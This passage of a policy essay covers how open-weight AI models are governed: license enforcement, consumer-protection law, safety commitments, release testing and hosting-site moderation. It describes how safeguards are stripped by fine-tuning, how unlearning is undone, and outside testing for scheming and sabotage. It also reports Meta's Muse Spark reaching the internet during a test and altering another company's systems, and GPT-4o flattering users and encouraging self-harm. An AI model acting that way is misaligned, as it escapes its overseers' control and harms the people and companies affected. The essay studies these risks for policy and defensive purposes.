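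Meta came closest to legal enforcement after the first Llama leaked in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted the weights. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that Meta later sent a legal notice to a small open-source project, but the details of its claims are not public.

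Companies like Meta can easily afford lawyers, so cost can't be the whole explanation. Henderson and Lemley suspect that AI companies are afraid of the precedent that enforcing their terms could set. Many of them trained their models on data from websites whose terms forbid it. If a court enforced Llama's terms, it might go on to enforce those websites' terms against Meta. If it refused, the ruling would weaken the terms Meta uses to keep other companies from collecting its data. Henderson and Lemley also expect companies to enforce bans on competition long before bans on harmful use, because competition costs them money.

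Companies sue over restrictions on use when they know the other party and have something to lose. Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed its data to Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, Fastcase accused Alexi of using the data for purposes the license didn't allow, then terminated the license and sued when Alexi refused to stop. Unlike Fastcase, which had a signed agreement with a known customer, Heron doesn't know who most of the people who download its model are and has no signed agreement with them.

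### When a broken pledge is deceptive

So far the releaser has been the one trying to enforce a pledge. Suppose instead that Heron promises on its website never to work with armed forces, then secretly adapts its model for a defense ministry. Heron may have broken the law even though it signed no contract about this.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. The agency has often used this law against companies that broke promises about privacy. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled charges that it had misled users about whether their messages disappeared.

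Heron's secret work for the ministry fits this pattern well. The public response to Anthropic's refusal showed that a promise about military work can evidently matter to customers. But the promise has to be specific enough to be false. If Heron had promised only to use AI "for peaceful purposes", it could argue that it meant "peaceful" in the loose sense of non-aggressive.

Meta's exemptions for allied armies would be hard to call deceptive, because Meta announced them publicly and had never promised in its policy not to make any.

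Only the FTC can enforce section 5. The president appoints its commissioners, and they seem unlikely to pursue a company for secretly helping their own country's military. The FTC Act also does not cover most nonprofits, so it would rarely apply to community projects such as DIYbio.

Some state laws let members of the public sue over false advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California resident accused Nike of making false statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. California's Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, so false-advertising law could apply to them, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million. But in 2004, California voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property. Someone who downloaded Heron's free model because of its pledge may not meet that requirement.

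European Union consumer law is more explicit: under the directive on unfair commercial practices, breaking a code of conduct that a company claims to follow can count as misleading consumers. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and breaking it must be likely to affect what consumers buy. If a drone company advertised that it followed ArduPilot's code, the code's ban on weaponization might be firm enough. The DIYbio codes would probably fail the test because they are explicitly aspirational.

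### Whether outsiders can enforce somebody else's license

Contract law sometimes lets someone outside an agreement, called a third-party beneficiary, sue to enforce it. That person usually has to show that the agreement was meant to benefit them, not just that it did. If courts applied this rule generously to model licenses, a developer's reluctance to sue over its own license would matter less.

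The leading test is Software Freedom Conservancy's lawsuit against Vizio. The nonprofit, which promotes free software, bought Vizio televisions that ran on programs under the GPL, a license that entitles people who receive a program to its source code. It asked Vizio for the code, considered the responses incomplete, and sued in a California state court in 2021. It sued as a customer because it didn't claim to have written the software. The nonprofit says on its page about the case that it wants the source code and no money.

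A federal judge sent the suit against Vizio back to state court, reasoning that a duty to hand over source code goes beyond anything in copyright law. In December 2023, the state court agreed that copyright law did not override the claim and declined to dismiss it before trial, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). In February 2026, the state judge found it still unsettled whether customers can enforce the GPL and left the question for a jury, as Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains. heise online's *TV Software* therefore overstates the 2023 rulings when it describes them as establishing that customers can enforce the license.

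The nonprofit also argues that Vizio made it a direct promise. A menu on the televisions allegedly offered the source code on request, and an employee of the nonprofit says they accepted the offer through customer support. The parties dispute when this happened and who made the request. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gives August 10, 2026 as the trial date, and no verdict appears to have been reported.

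A win for the nonprofit would be of limited help to opponents of military AI. The GPL entitles each recipient to the source code, which a court can order a company to hand over, but a military ban doesn't name anyone it is supposed to benefit. People living under a drone's flight path could argue that the ban exists to protect them, but so could almost everyone on Earth, and courts are reluctant to recognize obligations to unlimited numbers of people. Heron could solve this by stating in its license that people harmed by military use may sue, much as Mitchell proposed for victims of abuse. They could still sue only users who had accepted the license.

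The direct-promise argument suggests a limit on claims against Heron itself. Vizio's menu contained an offer that a customer could accept. When Heron announces in a blog post that it will never work with armies, it asks nothing of readers and offers them nothing in return. A customer who spent money on Heron's model because of the post might have a claim based on that reliance, but a member of the public who only approved of the post would not.

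### Why a promise can usually be withdrawn

American courts generally don't enforce a promise unless the other side gave something in exchange or reasonably relied on it. Heron can therefore announce that it has changed its mind and sign a contract with the ministry the next day. This would be deceptive only if Heron intended to break the promise when it made it, or kept advertising it afterward. In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons, apparently without legal consequences.

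The law protects past dealings better than future ones. In 2004, the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected. The FTC called this unfair. Similarly, if Heron promised customers that it would never show their photographs to an army, it would have trouble changing the rule for photographs it already held. Most users of an open-weight model give the releaser nothing, so they have no past dealings of this kind to protect.

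Heron could make its promise harder to withdraw by giving someone else the power to enforce it. For instance, it could sign a contract with a charity agreeing to pay a fixed sum if it ever worked for an army. Companies rarely volunteer for this, since a public pledge is easy to make partly because they can change course later.

### Laws that hold developers to what they publish

Legislators have started to require large AI developers to keep some of their promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law has no exemption for open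 weights.

SB 53 turns a voluntary safety plan into a legal duty, but the developer still writes the plan and may change it. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and explain why it made the change. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity, which matters more for peaceful-purpose pledges. Helping the US military in a lawful operation would not by itself violate a developer's plan, unless the developer had chosen to include a military ban. The law does not cover small releasers such as Heron.

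The EU's AI Act places fewer requirements on open models than on closed ones. Developers of general-purpose models must normally document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, including any acceptable use policy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that developers don't have to enforce the policy. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

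The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models may discourage use restrictions. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, models licensed only for research or noncommercial use don't qualify, though proportionate safety restrictions are allowed. A developer that bans all military use, including in payroll and military hospitals, might have to argue that its ban is proportionate to keep the exemption. The Act also doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so regulators can't use it directly to enforce a peaceful-purpose pledge against an army.

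China goes further in one respect because, as Klyman notes, its rules require companies offering generative AI services to act against users who break the law, for example by warning them or suspending their access. The state, rather than the company, decides what is forbidden.

A legislature could also back a license term with a statute. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to add hidden labels to AI-generated content, and to require by contract that licensees keep the labeling function working. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A similar law could require developers to revoke the licenses of users who break a ban on military use. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the California law will have much effect on open-weight models, because the developer has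 little incentive to look for violations and the contract may not be enforceable.

### Whether terms matter without a court

An unenforceable clause can still change what people do. In a review of the acceptable use policies of 30 developers, 12 of which release open weights, Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions. Klyman describes the policies as difficult to enforce and says that developers rarely disclose how they enforce them, but concludes that they have a significant effect on the market. A plausible reason is that companies comply to avoid legal risk, as Contractor and colleagues expected, and they can do so without knowing whether the Second Circuit would uphold a ban.

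Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may follow terms to avoid a lawsuit, even one they would probably win. They have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep agreements that no court would enforce. Terms can also signal a developer's values to customers, employees and regulators.

Legal risk did not deter the ChatBIT researchers, but few developers seem to write their policies with militaries in mind. Only seven of the policies in Klyman's review explicitly mention weapons, compared with 26 that mention harassment.

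Henderson and Lemley argue that courts should be wary of enforcing private restrictions even where they could. Researchers who take the terms seriously may avoid testing a model's safety, while people with bad intentions ignore them. One clause in the policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to get around the model's safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. Terms can also mislead legislators into thinking that somebody is dealing with misuse. Enforcement would also give a few large companies the power to decide what everyone else may do with a basic technology. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses, because voters can at least hold legislators accountable.

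They concede that private terms have some advantages. The US Constitution's protection of free speech prevents Congress from banning some kinds of hate speech and disinformation, but a company can forbid them in a contract. They would accept enforcement of some narrow restrictions on harmful use.

For most misuse, the case for preferring legislation is convincing. A law against sexual deepfakes applies to everyone, including people who never saw a license, and prosecutors can enforce it without determining who owns the weights. Military use is harder because the likely violator is the government itself. A legislature could forbid its army from using AI in a certain way, but if it wants the army to have AI, it has no reason to help a developer block military use.

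## What developers promise and do about safety before release

Courts can do little for a developer once its weights are public, but before release the developer decides what to train the model on, how to test it, and whether to publish the weights at all. In 2024 and 2025, most large open-weight developers made public promises about these decisions. Few have since shown that their testing accounts for the fact that anyone can retrain published weights.

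### The Seoul, Chinese and European commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories include Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the company considered severe risks intolerable. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

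An open-weight developer will find a safety promise harder to keep than a closed one will, because filtering requests and vetting customers won't help once the weights are public. The open-weight developer may have to withhold the model to keep its promise.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, made similar promises through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about risks. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they didn't have to name a level of risk at which they would hold a model back.

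The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues explain that because developers can hardly monitor a model after publishing its weights, the Code steers them toward safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Responsibility can also pass to a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks, because that company becomes the model's legal provider, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI.

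Meta publicly refused to sign the Code, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance in some other way.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | EU Code, as of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signed | No | Refused |
| Mistral | Signed | No | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | No | Signed |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed | Signed | No |
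| DeepSeek | No | Signed | No |
| Alibaba | No | Signed | No |

These commitments mostly concern catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. None of them is a peaceful-purpose pledge, so a developer could keep them all while supplying an army with software for choosing targets.

The Seoul signatories appointed no one to check whether they kept their commitments, so the evidence comes from outside observers. The Centre for Future Generations compared developers' safety practices in 2024 and found large disparities, and Özcan and colleagues still found practices uneven in mid-2025. Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type, which included no testing of what its models could do. Meta did have a safety framework, but it released its most advanced open models that year without publishing an assessment against it. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing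 such assessments, so the release did not violate it.

The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI appeared in November 2026, 21 months after the Seoul deadline. It is detailed and states openly what remains unsolved. But its recommendations are for developers in general, so the public can't tell from it which ones Z.ai will follow.

### Why refusal rates say little

In a common safety test, evaluators send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. In 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking and biology tasks. It refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology (research that can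 serve medicine or weapons).

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a somewhat milder result. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did, which implies that they blocked some. The model also seemed more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying, than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. The two evaluators probably used different questions.

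Both results apply only to the model as Z.ai released it. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one refuses 95% of harmful requests and the other refuses none. If someone retrains both to comply, they become equally dangerous, because the retraining removes the first model's refusals. CAISI makes the same caveat about its own tests.

Refusals still stop people who don't know how to retrain a model or wouldn't bother, and they prevent some accidents. A model that refuses nothing, as GLM-5.2 did in SaferAI's tests, lacks even this protection. But a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is protected against a skilled adversary.

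Tse and colleagues want developers to measure the worst behavior that an adversary who has the weights could get from a model. Prompting a model gives only a lower bound on its worst behavior, because testers may not find the prompt that elicits it. Testers get closer to the upper bound if they have the weights and try to make the model dangerous, for instance by training it on harmful material or editing its parameters.

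The framework divides potential attackers into four groups by skill and resources, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to organizations with as much money and computing power as the original developer. Even a developer that worries mainly about ordinary users would be mistaken to test only what they can do, because one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone to download.

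Refusal rates are more misleading for larger models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the larger a model is, the more dangerous capability it gains when its safeguards are removed. A developer planning a bigger model should therefore estimate this gain before training starts.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm. It delayed the release for more testing, and its researchers retrained the larger model as an attacker might.

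Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the retrained versions with other open and closed models.

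The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both areas. Compared with existing open-weight models, it may have slightly raised the available biological capability. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method. One was the evaluation nonprofit METR (2025), which made 17 recommendations. Each had to concern catastrophic risk and either the testing of dangerous capabilities or additional evaluations, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days. OpenAI adopted nine and, in METR's judgment, at least partially addressed all six that METR considered most urgent. One of these was to run more checks on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. METR recommended this because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology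 tests on which performance had not passed the baseline, which left the verdict on biological danger heavily dependent on it.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. The complaint is slightly unfair given METR's review, but OpenAI chose the reviewers, limited what they could recommend and made the final decision alone.

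The study also measured only what one team could achieve in the summer of 2025. People keep finding better ways to train models and better software to connect them to, so the worst case may get worse after release even though the weights of gpt-oss don't change. The study covered only two kinds of catastrophe, and it did not test military uses such as helping an artillery unit find targets.

### How common such tests are

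OpenAI's example did not become the norm. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues.

The broadest evidence comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly borrow their evaluation practices from closed models, which don't have the same risks. They propose four criteria for evaluations suited to open-weight models and apply them to 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

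The developers of the other 36 families may have done more than the public record shows, but an undisclosed test is about as useful to the public as no test. The MIT researcher Stephen Casper, who worked on the RAND review, has also looked at what the makers of popular open-weight models report about their safety work. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he said there is little consistent or reliable reporting on what developers do and how much of it.

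Thinking Machines gives a fuller account of how it tested its Inkling models than most developers do. Its July 2026 paper, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, describes three kinds of testing. The company ran its own tests on dangerous knowledge, misuse and harmful prompts that combine text with images or sound. It gave four outside organizations early access to look for problems, including scheming and sabotage by the model. It also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and repeated the dual-use tests on them. These versions were no more useful for building weapons or hacking than open-weight models that people could already download.

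But the post contains no scores, so readers cannot check the company's comparisons. Other documents provide little of the missing information. The programmer Willison (2026) remarked in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than those of other American laboratories, and he found almost nothing of interest in the documentation on training data.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

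A developer that finds a dangerous capability can try to remove it before release by training the finished model to forget it, which researchers call unlearning. This hasn't worked well. Tse and colleagues cite research in which unlearning hid dangerous knowledge without removing it, and training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored it. Casper says that even the best methods applied after training usually withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at most. Few developers seem to have tried such methods on released models. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no tamper-resistant safeguards in Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.

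A better approach is to keep the model from learning the material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, calls this "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

The leading experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, including Casper. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Before training some of the models, they searched the data for terms associated with biological threats and removed documents that looked dangerous. They then tried to teach the finished models the missing subject through further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, at least ten times as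 much as models protected by methods applied after training. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks.

Filtering also takes fairly little computing power. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that it used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. A failed filter can waste more, because the developer may discover the problem only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

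Other results are less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues found that the filtering they tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that, in models trained on genetic sequences, retraining sometimes recovered the excluded knowledge quickly. Casper and colleagues think that the details of the filter matter, and that developers publish too little about their filters to compare them. Filtering seems to work when it removes a whole scientific field, but it doesn't work well for narrow topics or for general habits such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests.

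Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data limits the help the model can give on its own, but the model can still use that information if a user supplies it. When a user pastes in a manual or connects the model to a search engine, it can read and reason about the text like any other.

Filtering training data is probably hardest to apply to hacking. Thinking Machines points out that much biological knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, such as the right reagent or temperature, which a model learns from particular documents. A developer can leave those documents out and still have a good general model. But programmers need to find and fix the same flaws that attackers exploit, so a model that is good at writing code has to understand how code goes wrong. When Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, the model's score on a security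 benchmark fell only modestly, which fits this explanation.

A developer with a peaceful-purpose pledge could try the same method. Heron could leave every picture of a tank, airfield or warship out of its training data, so that its aerial-photograph model never learned to recognize them. This would hinder a malicious hobbyist, but an army has thousands of its own photographs of tanks and the staff to label them, so it could teach the model what Heron had left out. Filtering works best against people who can't easily get the missing material.

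### Opening access in stages

Developers can also give defenders a head start. Thinking Machines proposes widening access step by step, and only when the evidence supports it.

- At first, a limited group uses the model through the company's servers. Security teams can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool.
- Selected defenders and researchers get more, such as the ability to fine-tune the model on the company's servers or to study its internal workings.
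- The public gets monitored access, which shows the company how people try to misuse the model.
- The company publishes the weights, if what it has learned so far suggests that this is safe.

Hosted fine-tuning is the most interesting of these steps, because it offers much of what people want from open weights. Customers can adapt the model to their own data, but the company can still watch what they do and cut them off. (The company has a commercial interest here, since it sells such a service, called Tinker.)

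Z.ai used a shorter version of this approach in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which had made large gains in cybersecurity. It published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and released the weights only after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic had instead chosen a lasting restriction, requiring organizations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

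Two weeks is a short time to repair software worldwide, and defenders outside the group of partners had even less time. But defenders may have had more warning from closed models. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, so defenders with access to the closed models have usually seen similar abilities already.

Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, cite GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Their framework sorts models into risk zones. A developer can release a model in full if it is in the green zone, which requires the risk to be acceptable even for malicious derivatives. The developer should restrict or stage access to a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone model. If a model is found to be in the red zone after its weights are public, the developer can no longer act alone, and mitigation falls to hosting sites, defenders and governments.

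Neither company has settled when to move to the next stage. Thinking Machines admits it hasn't decided what evidence would justify a wider release or should stop one, and promises a more detailed framework. Until it publishes one, outsiders can't tell whether the company has followed its own plan.

Staged access would also let a developer enforce a peaceful-purpose pledge until it releases the weights. While Heron's model runs only on its own servers, Heron can turn a defense ministry away or close its account, but once Heron publishes the weights, the ministry can download them like anyone else. A developer that cares more about its pledge than about openness would have to stop at hosted fine-tuning and never release the weights.

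### What a recall achieves

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models, and withdrew it within about a day. The team said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a required step that checks whether a model produces hateful or abusive text. By then, people had downloaded the weights and were uploading copies to Hugging Face and elsewhere, which the models' Apache 2.0 license allowed.

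There is no sign that WizardLM-2 was especially dangerous. By recalling it, Microsoft stopped distributing a model that hadn't passed its own process, and newcomers no longer found it on an official page. But copies remained available, and Microsoft could not attach a warning to them or replace them with a corrected version.

A year later, OpenAI had a similar problem with a closed model, GPT-4o. Testers found that its April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If it had turned out to have the same flaw, OpenAI could have published a better version, but each user would have had to choose to switch.

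The WizardLM-2 episode also suggests that a company's internal rules can fail simply because somebody forgets a step. A closed-model developer can run a forgotten test the next week, but open weights have to be checked before the upload, ideally by someone other than the people eager to publish.

### Who checks

In 2026, the Trump administration started a voluntary safety review for advanced AI models. Little is known about it, but it apparently excludes open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies against possible restrictions on Chinese open models.

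MacCarthy considers it illogical to exclude open-weight models from testing, and uses Meta's Muse Spark as an example. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet because a testing contractor had misconfigured its systems, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. He sees no reason why that plan should exempt version 1.2 from the testing that version 1.1 needed.

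Reviewers could test what an open-weight model can do without its guardrails, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This kind of review would be more useful for open weights than for closed ones, because nobody can correct a mistake after release. It would also answer the usual objection that reviewing open-weight models is pointless because bad actors will use a version without guardrails. MacCarthy instead replies that people can remove safety features from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. That reply is weaker, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can watch for abuse and stop it.

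MacCarthy also wants the government to ban open-weight models that fail. He argues that a ban would apply to Hugging Face and the American cloud companies, and so keep these models away from ordinary users. Determined people would still get them. He concedes that the ban would not apply to companies and computing centers abroad, and hopes for cooperation with China.

For now, government testers mostly assess open-weight models after release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on July 8. The British AI Security Institute likewise compared open-weight models that were already public. Such testing is easy because it doesn't require the developer's permission. Testers can use their findings to warn users and help defenders prepare, but they can't change the decision to release.

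### Measuring only the added risk

Many developers would answer that safety tests should measure marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already available. By this reasoning, if people can already download three models that explain a dangerous procedure, withholding a fourth deprives everyone of its benefits without protecting anyone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned from an international group of experts, noted high-level agreement on evaluating openness this way. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry statement, similarly calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated" risk.

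OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on such comparisons. The approach is sensible for most models because it spares small developers expensive tests of models far behind the frontier. Tse and colleagues would ask for only a simple evaluation of these models, and would reserve outside audits and the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

When developers measure the risk a new model adds to that of existing open-weight models, the baseline rises with each release. Suppose each new model is 5% better at some dangerous task than the best one before it, and every developer considers 5% immaterial. After 15 releases, open models are about twice as good at the task, though no developer judged that its own model added much risk. If one company publishes a powerful model without testing it, even a careful competitor can then truthfully report that its own model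 adds little.

The choice of comparison also matters. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability can be tolerable in a closed model, where the developer can still step in, but too dangerous in an open one. Waiting for "demonstrated" risk works only if developers can respond once the risk is demonstrated, and they can't recall weights they have released.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review how much risk has built up across releases. They would also let the acceptable level of risk depend on how well society can cope, so better software defenses or stricter screening of DNA orders could justify releasing a model that would have been too risky a year earlier.

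A developer can avoid the moving baseline by fixing a limit in advance, as the Seoul signatories promised to do. OpenAI partly did this in its study by checking gpt-oss against its own danger threshold as well as against rival models. Thinking Machines, which did not exist when companies signed in Seoul, explained its decision on Inkling almost entirely by comparing the model with other open-weight models. It says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, but it has not named a capability that would make it keep a model's weights private.

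## How hosting sites and hobbyists deal with misuse

Hosting sites can delete copies of a model that its developer cannot recall. Hugging Face and Civitai store the files, and their staff can see which account uploaded each one and suspend it. These sites are the obvious place for a community to apply its rules to models that are already public.

In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) examined how Hugging Face, Civitai and the code-sharing site GitHub have handled disputed models. They argue that models are harder to moderate than posts or pictures. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks a rule, but a model may contain forbidden material memorized in training and can also produce new material. The same image generator can make a book cover or a fake nude, and the moderator has only the model file to judge.

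### What the sites forbid

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from 2021, set almost no rules and mostly reserved the company's right to remove anything that concerned it. Since June 2023, a single list of restrictions has covered models, datasets and comments. Among other things, it bans all sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and malware. The company explains in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that it emphasizes consent because the law on AI is still changing.

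The 2023 list also restricts content that promotes "weapons development", which is about the closest a large hosting site comes to a peaceful-purpose pledge. This restriction probably wouldn't affect Heron's aerial-photograph model, even if an army used the model to find targets, because the model doesn't promote anything.

Hugging Face also restricts content that violates "an applicable License", which could help Heron more. The site can therefore enforce a behavioral-use clause on its own pages, though no developer appears to have enforced one in court. Heron could ask Hugging Face to remove the hobbyist's copy that lacks the license file, but a defense contractor that had already downloaded that copy could keep using it.

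A site that enforces license terms will sometimes enforce ones that most of its users would reject. Hugging Face has enforced a use restriction at least once, in 2023, when it removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice because the license of some underlying software prohibited political activities. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether the removal request came under official pressure. Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had made it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that the site still hosted similar models of President Biden. When Chinese authorities asked GitHub to remove Xi voice models in 2021, it apparently left many of them online.

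GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* policy bans projects designed to make child sexual abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. This is sensible for tools with many uses, although a developer can avoid the ban by describing a harmful tool in neutral language.

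Sites can also restrict a model without removing it. On Hugging Face, uploaders can gate a model's downloads, and moderators can label it "Not for All Audiences", lower its ranking or disable its browser demo. These measures mostly stop casual users, because anyone with some skill can run the model elsewhere.

In 2025, Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, raised concerns about compliance. Australians had used models from the site to make sexual images of real children. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must now take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make child sexual abuse material or pro-terrorist content.

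### GPT-4chan, from complaint to removal

In the summer of 2022, the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher further trained an open-weight language model from EleutherAI on over 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post on that board more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a browser.

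One graduate student tried the demonstration four times with harmless tweets and described the results on the model's discussion page. One reply was just a racial slur. Another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the demonstration and one-click deployment. The staff eventually blocked all access. The company had no content policy for such a case, so it improvised and wrote a more detailed policy afterward.

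The process for handling complaints is now more regular. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, a user clicks "Report the repository", picks a reason and describes the problem, which opens a public discussion. Moderators review the report and may then ask the uploader for changes, lower the model's ranking, label it, disable it, or suspend the account, according to ConductAtlas. An uploader who disagrees can complain by email.

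Discussing a complaint in public is reasonable when a model generates hateful text, but it is much worse for a woman who finds a model of herself, because her complaint would lead more people to it.

Reporting a model doesn't always get it removed. When reporters for Transformer's article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* sent Hugging Face the addresses of models made to imitate teenage celebrities, the company removed some and left others, despite its policy.

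Even a prompt removal affects only one site. In 2019, the creator of DeepNude, a program that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it after a public outcry. GitHub then removed copies that other people had posted, but several copycat versions were on GitHub again in 2023. When Civitai began removing celebrity models that year, one user wrote of spending an hour downloading favorites before they disappeared. Civitai later introduced Vault, a private storage feature that it advertised as a way to keep access to models deleted from the site.

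### Models that imitate real people

Much of the evidence about misuse on hosting sites concerns small add-on files that teach an image generator to draw a particular person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". The first appeared in November 2022, and by the end of 2024 people had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times.

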